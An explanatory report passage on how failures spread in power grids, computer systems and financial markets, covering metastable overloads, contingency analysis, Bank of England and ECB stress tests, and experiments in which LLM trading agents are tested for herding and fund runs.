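In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) describe a metastable failure as one that continues after its trigger has gone. An event such as a brief outage overloads the system, and a feedback loop then keeps it overloaded, usually until someone reduces the load or changes how the system responds to it.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. Any program that doesn't get an answer in time tries twice more. If the server stops for a minute, each request soon becomes three, so 180 arrive every second. When the server starts again, it can handle only 100 of these, so the queue keeps growing. The server runs at full capacity, but almost none of its answers are useful because the programs waiting for them have already timed out and tried again.

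With three attempts per request, operators have to reduce new requests to about 33 a second before the server can catch up. Once the queue has cleared, they can let the load return to 60. If the normal load had been below 33, the server would have recovered without help. At loads between 33 and 100, it can run normally for years, but a long enough interruption can leave it overloaded until operators intervene. Bronson and colleagues call this range vulnerable and note that companies often run their systems in it because it makes better use of the equipment.

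A gauge showing 60% of capacity would therefore make the safety margin look larger than it is. The server can handle another 40 requests a second while it is working, but its load is already 27 a second too high for it to recover by itself after an interruption. One remedy is to limit retries so that they add no more than 10% to the load. Only 66 requests a second would then arrive after the interruption, and the server could work through the queue.

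The lease problem in Amazon's outage fits the description of a metastable failure, though Amazon doesn't use the term. The original fault had gone by 2:25 a.m., but timeouts kept adding work to the queue, and the system recovered after engineers limited the load. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports, including at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. Public reports mostly cover large outages, so these figures don't show how common metastable failures are among smaller ones.

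Engineers need to test recovery separately. If they disconnect a database for ten seconds on a quiet night, everything may return to normal because few leases have had time to expire and little work is waiting. They would learn more by measuring the longest interruption the system can recover from without help at its busiest hour.

### Routes of spread and missed warnings

The flash crash and the AWS outage spread from one party or service to the next, while CrowdStrike's file hit computers whether or not they were connected to one another. The fault at Knight started inside the firm but reached other investors through market prices.

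| Case | Main route of spread | Was there a signal? | Did anyone see it? | What did people or automatic systems do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Selling passed between traders and markets; many firms then stopped trading at once | Yes, buy orders were running out | Yes, traders could see the order book | Many traders withdrew; the exchange paused the E-mini |
| Knight Capital | Faulty orders changed prices for other investors | Yes, 97 emails, then a growing position | Staff generally didn't read the emails, but they saw the position | Staff removed working code and made the problem worse |
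| CrowdStrike | Common-mode failure: the same file on every computer | Not in the tests, only once computers crashed | Yes, after release | The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes |
| AWS | Dependence on one database, followed by metastable overload | Amazon reports no warning before the first errors | Yes, engineers found the source in 50 minutes | Engineers restored the addresses, then limited the load |

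Better monitoring would have helped Knight most. Its staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, enough time to find out why an unused function was producing errors. Once trading began, each minute of delay cost about $10 million, and staff needed a way to stop the router without first understanding what was wrong with it.

Neither CrowdStrike nor Amazon had a clear signal before its failure began. Faster detection could have reduced the number of computers that received CrowdStrike's file, but it couldn't have repaired those that had already crashed. Amazon's engineers found the source fairly quickly, and most of EC2's outage came after they had fixed it.

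## Simulated stress: computer models and sector-wide exercises

Simulations let testers study failures that have not happened, such as the loss of a power line that is still in service or a market shock larger than any on record. The accuracy of the results depends on how well testers have modeled the responses of equipment and people. Grid engineers can calculate much of this from physics, while financial supervisors often have to ask firms how they would respond.

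### Contingency analysis

Grid operators use contingency analysis to check whether their grid meets the N-1 rule, typically every few minutes. The software starts with the state estimator's values for the voltages and flows across the grid. It then works through a list of possible losses, such as each line, transformer and large generator, calculates where the power would flow after each one, and compares those flows with the equipment's limits. If a loss would overload any equipment, operators usually change how much each power station produces until that loss would no longer cause an overload.

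Suppose a northern line carries 70 units and has a limit of 90, while a southern line carries 50. If the southern line trips, 60% of its flow moves to the northern line and the rest spreads over other lines. The northern line would then carry

70 + 0.6 × 50 = 100.

This is 10 over the limit, although the northern line is well within it now. To fix this, operators can reduce output at a power station on the exporting side of the two lines and increase output by the same amount at one near the customers. Suppose each unit they move reduces the flow on the northern line by 0.35 units and on the southern line by 0.25. Moving 20 units would leave the lines carrying 63 and 45. If the southern line then tripped, the northern line would carry 63 + 27 = 90, exactly its limit.

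The power station near the customers probably costs more to run, or operators would already have been using it. Customers therefore pay a little more every hour to guard against a loss that rarely happens. If the northern line can carry 100 units for fifteen minutes before it overheats, operators might wait and move the 20 units only after a trip. Waiting is cheaper, but it relies on someone noticing the trip and acting in time.

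The 60% share depends on the lines' connections and electrical properties. The software can calculate such shares in advance and reuse them as demand changes, so it can check thousands of possible outages quickly. But the shares change when any other line goes out of service. The software also needs accurate readings of the flows before the trip. If an old reading put the southern line at 30 instead of 50, the software would calculate a flow of 88 after the trip and report no problem. MISO was using out-of-date data in this way during the 2003 blackout.

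Fixed shares describe how power moves between lines, but not how voltage changes. Engineers can use them to screen for the worst losses, then run a full calculation that includes voltage for those cases. The full calculation finds only the state in which the grid would settle after a loss. It assumes that the grid does settle and that nothing else disconnects in the meantime.

### The first seconds after a loss

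Engineers use dynamic studies to test those assumptions. In these studies, equations describe generators, control systems and large loads, and a computer solves them in time steps of a few thousandths of a second. The results show whether the generators stay synchronized, whether oscillations die out, and whether the voltage recovers before protective equipment disconnects something.

Frequency provides a simple example. When a grid suddenly loses a power station, the missing energy comes at first from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slow down. The grid's frequency falls with them. If the generators on a 50-hertz grid store E megawatt-seconds of energy and the grid loses P megawatts, the frequency initially falls by about

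50 × P / (2E) hertz per second.

Suppose E is 160,000 and the grid loses 2,000 megawatts. The frequency falls by 0.31 hertz per second. If 2,500 megawatts of reserve power arrive two seconds after the loss, the frequency falls to about 49.4 hertz and then starts to recover.

Now suppose that solar plants producing 1,000 megawatts disconnect at 49.5 hertz, although the engineers' model keeps them connected down to 47.5. They disconnect after 1.6 seconds, which raises the shortage to 3,000 megawatts. The reserves can't cover that, so the frequency keeps falling until automatic equipment cuts off customers. The engineers had the physics right, but because one setting was wrong, their study would have shown the grid surviving.

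Planners in Virginia missed the data-centre losses for a similar reason. Collecting settings is tedious because they belong to many owners and can change whenever someone updates the equipment. Manufacturers may also treat their control software as confidential and supply a model that engineers can run but not inspect.

The best way to check a computer model is to simulate a real disturbance and compare the result with recordings. After growing oscillations broke up the grid of western North America on 10 August 1996, engineers simulated the event with their standard planning models, but the simulated oscillations died out. The engineers had to correct the models to match the recordings, and the match showed only that the models could reproduce that one disturbance.

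### Testing banks separately and together

In a financial stress test, supervisors choose a scenario, such as a deep recession, and estimate the losses it would cause. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, notes that every bank in the regular EU-wide test faces the same scenario. This makes their results comparable. The Bank of England runs a similar test for UK banks, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) includes each bank's results.

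Giving every bank the same scenario isn't enough to make such a test system-wide, because each bank may still calculate its losses as if the others did nothing. A test run that way omits second-round effects, which are the further losses that firms cause one another by reacting to the shock. Some of these losses come from unpaid debts, which clearing models can calculate, and others come from asset sales that push down prices.

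Suppose ten banks each hold bonds worth 100 units and have 10 units of capital, of which they must keep at least 3. In the scenario, bond prices fall by 6%. Each bank loses 6 and has 4 left, so all ten pass. But they are now close to the minimum, and each sells 20 units of bonds. If every 100 units sold lowers the price by a further 1%, the 200 units sold in total lower it by 2%. Each bank loses about 1.7 more, on the bonds it sells and those it keeps. That leaves each with 2.3, so all ten fail.

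If only one bank sold, it would lose less than 0.2 and still pass. A tester who examined the banks separately would therefore find each of the ten decisions sensible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a related theoretical argument about firms whose AI agents share one underlying model.

The result also depends heavily on how far the sales move the price. If every 100 units sold lowered the price by 0.5% instead of 1%, each bank would lose about 0.8 in the second round and pass. Supervisors can estimate this effect from ordinary trading, but it may be much larger in a crisis, when there are fewer buyers. They also have to guess how much each bank would sell.

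### The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise

The Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023, asking firms directly what they would do under stress. It describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world. The Bank of England (2024) says central banks had previously relied on computer models for system-wide analysis, which struggled to capture how firms behave under stress.

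About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both, also took part. The entities covered accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds) in 2023. The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms.

The scenario lasted ten working days and began with a geopolitical crisis. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the gilt market crisis of 2022. The extra yield that investors demanded on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as at the start of the pandemic in 2020. A mid-sized hedge fund then defaulted. The Bank therefore combined shocks close to the worst on record, although shares fell by less than in some past crises.

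In the first round, firms calculated the day-by-day effect on their own business and explained how they would respond. The Bank combined their answers and compared what firms expected of one another. In the second round, it told participants where their expectations didn't match and warned them that corporate bond sales could make the shock worse. It also made the scenario harsher to reflect their combined actions, then asked whether they would change their plans.

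The clearest mismatch was in repo, a form of borrowing in which a firm sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later. More than half of the fund managers thought they could use extra repo to meet at least some urgent cash needs. According to the banks' answers, over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Across all client types, banks were willing to increase repo lending to fewer than one in five of the participating entities.

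The banks had enough money to lend, but most held back because they worried that clients might default. This was prudent for each bank, but it could leave many funds short of cash at the same time. If supervisors had tested one fund alone, they might have concluded that it could survive by borrowing, without learning that its bank would refuse. The mismatch did limited damage in this scenario because few firms urgently needed extra repo.

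The corporate bond market did much worse. After the price shocks, firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of collateral calls. They mostly met these by handing over securities, but some then wanted to rebuild their reserves quickly. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to hold gilts with borrowed money, asked the schemes for £16.5 billion. Most of this request triggered standing instructions to sell particular assets, whatever the price.

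By the Bank's figures, pension schemes and LDI funds wanted to sell £4 billion of high-quality sterling corporate bonds, insurers £1.5 billion, and other investment funds and banks £1 billion each. The total was £7.5 billion, in a market that normally traded about £1 billion a day. Banks were willing to buy and hold about £4 billion, and five of them accounted for 85% of that. Other buyers would have arrived more slowly. The Bank concluded that the market could face a "jump to illiquidity", in which prices would have to fall fast before anyone could sell.

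The gilt market held up, but with little room to spare. Funds and pension schemes sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with roughly £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. These sales used 70% of what banks were willing to take on before they demanded better terms. Sales of another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. If the derivatives banks use to protect themselves had become much harder to trade, the original sales would have reached 130% of what banks were willing to take on.

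That small margin also depended on the starting date. The Bank used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market. A year later they were borrowing about £50 billion, so the exercise was partly out of date by the time the Bank published the results. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock in October 2024, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, more than doubling total sales.

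Two rounds of reactions may also be too few. Suppose every £1 of loss leads firms to take actions that cause a further £r of loss. An initial loss of £1 then grows to a total of £1/(1−r), of which two rounds capture £(1 + r + r²). That is £1.75 out of £2 if r is 0.5, but only £2.71 out of £10 if r is 0.9. The Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would cause significant further sales, which suggests that r was low in that market. But r could be higher in a scenario that left more firms close to their limits.

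### Private markets

The second system-wide exercise, which began in December 2025, covers private equity and private credit, in which investors buy companies or lend to them without using public markets. The scenario, which the Bank published in *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), lasts five years, compared with ten days in the first exercise. A supply shock causes a global recession, UK output falls by 4%, the Bank's interest rate rises to 7% and UK shares lose 35%.

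The longer period suits these markets because funds revalue their assets infrequently and many of their loans run for years. A fund might report little change in the first months of a recession and then have to correct its values sharply when it needs to refinance. The Bank wants to know whether lenders, investors and fund managers would value the same assets differently under stress. If a manager thinks a company is worth 100 and the lender thinks 70, the manager may be counting on a new loan that the lender won't make.

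All 46 participants are volunteers. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* reports that the Bank cannot compel private credit firms to take part, but that the best-known names have joined. Smaller or weaker firms that stayed out could be the first to sell, and the Bank would have to estimate what they would do.

After the first round, the Bank gives participants combined information about what the others did and lets them change their answers. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank was finishing that round in October 2026. The final report is due in 2027. A House of Lords committee had asked the Bank to hurry, but the Bank's governor kept to the original timetable, citing the demands on participating firms. In the first exercise, a delay of about a year was long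 enough for hedge funds to reverse their position.

### Cyber and operational exercises

A cyber stress test examines how a bank copes with losing the systems it needs to operate, rather than asking it to calculate losses from a financial scenario. The ECB ran its first such test with 109 banks between January and July 2024 (ECB, 2024). In the scenario, an attack got past every preventive measure and badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The test therefore assessed how banks would respond and recover, not how easily an attacker could get in.

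All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to recover IT systems in practice and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited these banks. The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve in areas such as meeting their own recovery targets, assessing their reliance on outside technology suppliers and properly estimating the losses from an attack.

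The recovery tests are much stronger evidence than the questionnaires, because a missing password or an unreadable back-up can make a recovery fail even when the written plan seems sound. But the tests covered only about a quarter of the banks. Even if all 28 recoveries had succeeded and the ECB had chosen the banks at random, the failure rate across all the banks could still be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three.

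The test seems to have led banks to spend more on cybersecurity. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), used confidential data on the 109 banks from 2019 to 2024 and found that investment in cybersecurity rose by about 45% after the ECB announced the test. Banks that had been spending less than expected, given their risks and finances, raised their investment by about 80% relative to the others.

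The 45% is hard to attribute to the test alone, since the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applied from January 2025, gave all these banks another reason to spend. The comparison between banks is more convincing. Low spenders under close supervision changed the most, while those under little supervision hardly changed, which makes it less likely that low spenders were simply catching up. The paper therefore gives good evidence that scrutiny raised spending, but it doesn't show that the banks can now recover faster.

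The Bank of England's 2024 test focused more on how firms' responses would affect one another. The Bank asked firms that provide or use wholesale financial services to model the impact of hypothetical disruptions, then discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority, its supervisory arm, published the findings in July 2025.

Some participants chose not to process any payments during the disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the findings. Some of them thought partial processing would make it harder to reconcile their records afterwards. Others believed the rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some payments. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that prioritising payments to protect financial stability was unlikely to break those rules, and that rigidly processing them in order was more likely to.

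This misunderstanding could have been expensive. Suppose a firm has 10,000 payments waiting and can process 500 by hand before the end of the day, and 200 of the payments make up 90% of the total value. If it takes payments in the order they arrived, it will process 5% of the value on average. If it starts with the largest, it will process at least 90%. If it processes none, every firm waiting for money will be short. Someone building a computer model would probably have assumed that the firm processed as many payments as it could.

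The test also raised the question of when to disconnect from a firm that has suffered an attack. Disconnecting may protect a bank from infection, but it also stops payments that other firms need. The findings recommend that firms explore whether they could keep a reduced connection, and that they understand in advance how to reconnect. Data centres that leave the grid to protect themselves pose a similar problem.

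In April 2026 the Bank of England launched a test of a failure at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says the findings will appear in summer 2027. Participation in these tests is voluntary. The Bank also plans to involve institutions it doesn't regulate, as observers and advisers. That could be particularly useful here, because banks can't say on their own how quickly a cloud provider would recover. A scenario in which the service simply returns at a set time would miss a slow recovery like the one after the Amazon outage.

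In *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (2026), Baudino, of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, compares cyber tests by the Bank of England, the ECB and the Danish financial supervisor. The paper distinguishes tests that focus on firms from those that focus on the system, and recommends choosing between them according to the test's purpose. The ECB's test focused mainly on firms, and the Bank of England's mainly on the system. A firm-focused test might show that a bank can restore its database within a day, while a system-focused one might show that other banks would wait three more days before reconnecting to it, so customers could still face disruption after the database is restored.

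### Relying on what firms say

The Bank can check some of what firms report in the system-wide exercises. A fund manager can't easily overstate how much it could borrow, because its lenders answer the same questions. The Bank also corrected discrepancies in firms' submissions and compared the results with its own models. But if a bank says it would buy £500 million of corporate bonds, no other firm's answer can confirm it. The Bank warns that decision makers may be more cautious about buying in a real crisis than they were in the exercise.

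A bank also has a reason to appear strong in a test that could affect how much capital it must hold. The system-wide exercises have no pass mark for individual firms, which probably makes candid answers more likely. Even so, a fund might not want to tell a regulator that it would be the first to sell.

Participants also know that the crisis isn't real, and they have time to consult colleagues and describe the response that the firm's policy requires. Under pressure, staff at Knight Capital removed working code, a step nobody there would have listed in a questionnaire. Baudino accepts that cyber stress tests can't fully reproduce a real incident, but values them because they let firms work through their plans. Testers can learn more about how people behave from realistic attacks on banks' live systems, though they still can't let those attacks do serious damage.

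The scenario reflects what its designers find plausible, and they naturally look to past crises. Firms do the same when they predict how others will respond. Clearing houses require their members to post initial margin, a form of collateral against future losses. In the Bank's 2024 exercise, members had to estimate how much more they would have to post, and their median estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Many members had assumed that the increase would resemble those in recent crises, but the clearing houses had already included those crises in their calculations. This error was on the safe side, but after several calm years the same method could produce an estimate that is far too low.

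Supervisors could check how reliable firms' answers are by keeping them until the next real shock, then comparing what each firm said it would do with what it did, allowing for differences between the shock and the scenario. They would learn more about self-reporting from a few such comparisons than from another round of questionnaires, although they can't choose when the shock will come.

### Starting from the failure

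Reverse stress testing makes the choice of scenario less important. Testers begin with a failure and look for events that could cause it. In the grid example, the northern line exceeds its limit after the southern line trips if its own flow plus 60% of the southern line's flow is more than 90. If the northern line carries 70, this happens when the southern line carries more than about 33. Engineers can then search their records and forecasts for hours when flows might reach these levels, including mild afternoons that nobody would have picked as a stressful case.

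Each of the ten banks counts as failing if it has less than 3 units of capital. A bank tested alone fails when bond prices fall by 7%. If all ten respond to the shock by selling 20 units each, as before, a fall of about 5.3% is enough. Testers who start from the failure don't have to decide in advance whether 5% or 6% is the right shock, but they still have to assume how the banks will react.

In 2026, the ECB ran a reverse stress test with 110 banks. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with 150 of capital and 1,000 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 15%, and would have to lose 30 of capital to reach 12% if those assets stayed the same. The target was somewhat harsher than the typical fall of 2.25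 to 2.5 points in past European banking crises, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

The banks came up with a wide range of causes, including wars, sanctions, interrupted energy supplies and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A single scenario written by the ECB could not have covered so many possibilities or fitted each bank's business as closely.

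Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB points out that if a bank needs an implausibly large shock, it may have little risk, or its model may not respond enough to the scenario. In an ordinary test, a model with that flaw would produce a small loss and make the bank look safe. Working backwards from the target makes the flaw easier to notice, because the bank has to propose an implausible shock before its model shows serious damage.

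Many banks also planned similar actions to rescue themselves, and the ECB warns that these may work less well if all the banks take them at once. Some banks expected their business to keep growing during a crisis. Both the plans and the growth forecasts could look reasonable in one bank's report, but supervisors had to read the reports together to see the problem with the similar plans.

But the ECB couldn't add up the results to estimate the effect on the whole system, because each bank had described a different crisis. One bank might have assumed interest rates rose while its main lender assumed they fell. Banks could also choose causes they found easy to model or comfortable to discuss. A supervisor could reduce this problem by starting with a failure of the system, such as a week in which nobody can sell corporate bonds, and asking every firm what would make it stop buying or start selling.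 The supervisor could then look for one event that would affect enough firms at once to cause the failure.

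## Experiments with interacting AI agents

Supervisors who ask a bank what it would do in a crisis have to trust the answer. But if an AI agent makes the decision, researchers can put the agent in a simulated crisis, then rerun the crisis with one detail changed. Researchers used this method to study herding and runs in several experiments from 2025 and 2026. Most of the experiments use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as investors.

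### Herding in the laboratory

In 2009 the economists Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment on herding with 32 finance professionals in London. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeats the experiment with LLMs in place of the professionals.

The asset in this game is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Eight traders act one after another, and each can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each trader has a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier trades. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase and about 84 after a second, because a purchase suggests that the buyer had good news.

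Before the computer picks who trades next, every trader states what they would do for each of the two possible signals. This shows when a trader would make the same trade whatever the signal, which the researchers call cascade trading. Cascade trading counts as herding if it follows the majority of earlier trades and as contrarian if it goes against the majority.

In the first version of the game, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, so traders always do best to follow their own signal. In the second, the price moves slowly because the market maker puts the chance of any news at only 15%. After two purchases, the price is about 58. A trader who knows the news is real would put the value at about 84 before seeing their own signal, and at about 69 after a bad one. Buying is therefore profitable with either signal, so traders do best to herd.

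| Decision | People, first version | AI agents, first version | People, second version | AI agents, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Does nothing on either signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

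The AI agents never herded in either version. All their cascade trades in the first version were contrarian. In the second, herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of their decisions.

The agents resisted the crowd partly because they ignored the information in earlier trades. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value in their written reasoning from their own signal alone. In one session the price had dropped to about 15.5, and two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal, reasoning that a bad signal made the asset worth 30. That would have been right before anyone had traded, but at a price of 15.5 a bad signal lowers the expected value to about 7, so they should have sold.

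An agent that ignores useful information costs its owner money, so a firm would probably try to correct it. Hansen and Lee imitated such a correction by adding guidance to the prompt, the written instructions an LLM receives. In the second version of the game, the guided agents herded in 47% of their decisions; in theory, they should have herded in 82%. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. They also made some unprofitable cascade trades, which Nagaraj and Lee cite as an unintended effect of tuning.

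Hansen and Lee write in their summary that agents herd when guided to maximise profit, but the prompt also told the agents when herding was optimal. A different prompt, which told each agent to act as a professional trader maximising its firm's profits, barely changed the results. The experiment therefore shows that LLMs will herd if told when it is profitable, but not that a general instruction to make money is enough. In a real market, nobody knows for certain when following the crowd will be profitable.

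The four models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first version, Meta's Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, but Amazon's Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in fewer than 40%. Each simulated market contained eight copies of one model, so the experiment can't show how different models would affect one another.

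Each model was tested in four sessions, with a total of 32 simulated traders making eight decisions each. Traders in the same session see the same prices, so their decisions are not independent. If each session counts as one trial, four sessions without herding are compatible with herding in up to about half of all sessions. Hansen and Lee also tried ten sessions and again found no herding in the second version, which lowers that limit to about a quarter.

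Hansen and Lee's definition of herding is narrower than the one most supervisors worry about, because it excludes traders who react alike to the same signal. In the second version of their experiment, 97% of the agents' decisions followed the same simple rule, and the agents traded differently only because they had different signals. Eight agents with the same signal would nearly always have made the same trade. They leave this problem to other researchers. Nagaraj and Lee argue that using different models would not be enough to prevent such joint movements, because agents can also come to act alike through the environment they interact in.

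### Markets and funds run by agents

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic market, with dividends and an order book that keeps unfilled orders from one round to the next. Each agent's prompt assigns it a role, such as value investor, market maker, or momentum trader (one who buys shares that have been rising). In one example, a speculator expects a dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5%, so it values the share at 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. With the price at $29, the speculator offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

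The agents stuck to their roles even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of roles, the market produced bubbles or underreacted to news. The simulation can show that a certain mix of traders is unstable, but not how often bubbles would occur in a real market, because the researcher chooses the mix. Someone testing a real market would need to know the prompts that firms use, just as the grid planners in Virginia needed to know the data centres' settings.

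*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB research bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), studies runs on an investment fund. Each agent decides whether to keep its money in the fund or withdraw it early. If the fund's investments are weak, every agent should withdraw, but strong enough investments survive even if everyone does. In between, each agent does better by doing what the others do, so theory allows either a run or no run.

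The full working paper, *Ex Machina*, compares LLMs with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, updating their estimate of each choice's payoff after each result. When there was no risk that the fund's investments would default, both kinds of agent left weak funds and stayed in strong ones. When there was a risk of default, all the Q-learning agents left even when the fund was strong, but the LLMs did not.

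Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning agents' behaviour to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.8, while leaving always pays 1. A program that moves its estimate halfway towards each new result would cut its estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9 after a single default. It would then leave every time and get no further results from staying to correct the estimate. If the estimate had been too high, the program would have stayed, and further results would soon have corrected it.

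Programs of this kind sometimes try the other choice at random, which gives them a chance to recover, but the researchers found that limited exploration kept the bias in place. If the program in the example learned more slowly, moving its estimate only a tenth of the way towards each result, it would take six defaults in a row to make it leave. A tester therefore could not predict a run from knowing only that a fund's investors used Q-learning.

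The LLMs had trouble when the fund's strength was in the middle range, where the choice to stay or leave depends on what others will do. Identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about one another, so some left and others stayed. They became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate report on the fund's strength. This consistency made them easier to predict but not necessarily safer, since agents that agree a fund is weak will all leave at once.

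| | Hansen and Lee | Lopez-Lira | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does each agent decide? | Whether to buy, sell or do nothing, one trader at a time | Which orders to place on a simulated exchange | Whether to take its money out of a fund |
| Does it pay to do what others do? | Only if the price is slow to adjust | It depends on the mix of traders | Yes, unless the fund is very weak or very strong |
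| What shapes the agents' behaviour? | The model and the rules of the game | The model and the role in its prompt | Past results for Q-learning agents, reasoning for LLMs |
| What happened? | No herding without guidance | Bubbles or weak reactions to news | Runs by Q-learning agents, split decisions by LLMs |

Much of the difference in results comes from the games the agents played. In Hansen and Lee's first version, a trader gains nothing by copying others because the price already includes what they know. In the fund, an investor who stays while others leave may lose money. How the agents learn also matters: the Q-learning agents had experienced defaults, while the LLMs had only read about the risk. An LLM that keeps a record of its past losses and consults it before each decision might behave more like the Q-learning agents, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

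The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are working on another test, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will put LLM-based asset managers in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to observe how the agents interpret information, divide their capital and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The comparison should help show whether LLMs are the cause when many managers sell together, since fixed rules can also make many firms act at once, as automatic limits did in the 2010 flash crash.

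### How one agent's error reaches others

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. Using green for good news and red for bad made little difference on average. When they used red for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were the exact opposite of what the signals called for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was responsible. It got every decision wrong, even though its instructions stated what each colour meant. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved much as it had before the change.

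In this game, an error misleads everyone who trades later, because every trade moves the price as if it carried information. If the first trader has good news but sells by mistake, the price falls to 30 instead of rising to 70. The next trader's correct purchase only brings it back to 50.

The damage is much greater when all the traders share the flaw. Suppose the asset is worth 100, and six of the eight traders have good news. If all eight follow their signals, the price ends at about 97. If all eight do the opposite, it ends at about 3. If only two have the flaw, and both have good news, the price ends at 50 because buyers and sellers cancel out. The price no longer reflects the traders' information, but it isn't badly wrong.

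Teams of agents that write software or handle customers' requests can pass on errors more directly, because each agent works from what the previous one produced. If five agents work in sequence and each introduces an error into 2% of jobs, nearly 10% of jobs finish with at least one error. A sixth agent that checks the work and catches nine errors in ten would reduce this to about 1%. But if a third of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it catches only 60% of all errors, and nearly 4% of jobs are still faulty. A checker that runs on the same model as the rest of the team is more likely to share its misunderstandings.

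To measure this in a real team, an experimenter could plant one known error in one agent's output and count the agents that accept it and pass it on. This would give the λ of a branching process, which the experimenter could use to estimate how many faulty outputs a single error eventually causes. The experimenter should plant several kinds of error, because a checker may easily catch a wrong sum but miss a plausible false statement. The unsafe switching advice in the example by Thapa and colleagues was a plausible false statement, since it looked consistent with procedure.

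### An index of shared models

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a stress test for a market in which many firms rely on similar AI. Supervisors would imagine an extreme error in the signal that all the models share, measure how similar the models are, and include the second-round effects of the trades that follow. The proposal also includes an "AI Monoculture Index", which multiplies three numbers:

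index = adoption × similarity × feedback.

Adoption is the share of institutions that use AI. Similarity is how much their models' errors have in common. Feedback is how much a wrong price changes the true value it is supposed to reflect. For example, if models wrongly mark down a company's bonds, the company may have to pay more to borrow and become weaker. With feedback of 0.28, a price that is 10 below the true value lowers that value by 2.8 in the next period.

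Similarity matters because averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. If 100 independent forecasts each have a typical error of 1, their average has a typical error of 0.1. If the forecasts have a similarity of 0.6, the typical error of the average is about 0.61, and another thousand forecasts would hardly reduce it.

Meng and Chen put adoption at 0.70, similarity at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, so the index is

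0.70 × 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.118.

To estimate how much the market amplifies a loss, they divide this product by a measure of how strongly trades move prices, which gives r. The original loss then grows by a factor of 1/(1−r), the same formula as for the expected size of a cascade. They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, so a 10% loss would grow to between 11.8% and 15.4%.

The index leaves out the effect of trades on prices, so two markets with the same value of 0.118 could be at opposite ends of that range. The index is more useful for comparing changes in one market. If similarity halved to 0.30 and nothing else changed, the index would fall to 0.059 and the 10% loss would grow to between 10.8% and 12.1%.

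All three inputs depend on assumptions. Meng and Chen infer AI adoption from the growing similarity of US investment managers' quarterly holdings, rather than from a count of firms using AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two managers' holdings rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. This change is small, and the growth of index investing could explain part of it, although Meng and Chen try to control for this.

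The similarity of the models is estimated from investment returns, which differed 36% less between pairs of AI-using firms than between other pairs. This percentage is modeled as the square of the similarity, so the similarity is 0.60. A supervisor who entered 0.36 instead by mistake would get an index of 0.071. The estimate also assumes that AI and human forecasts have the same amount of individual error.

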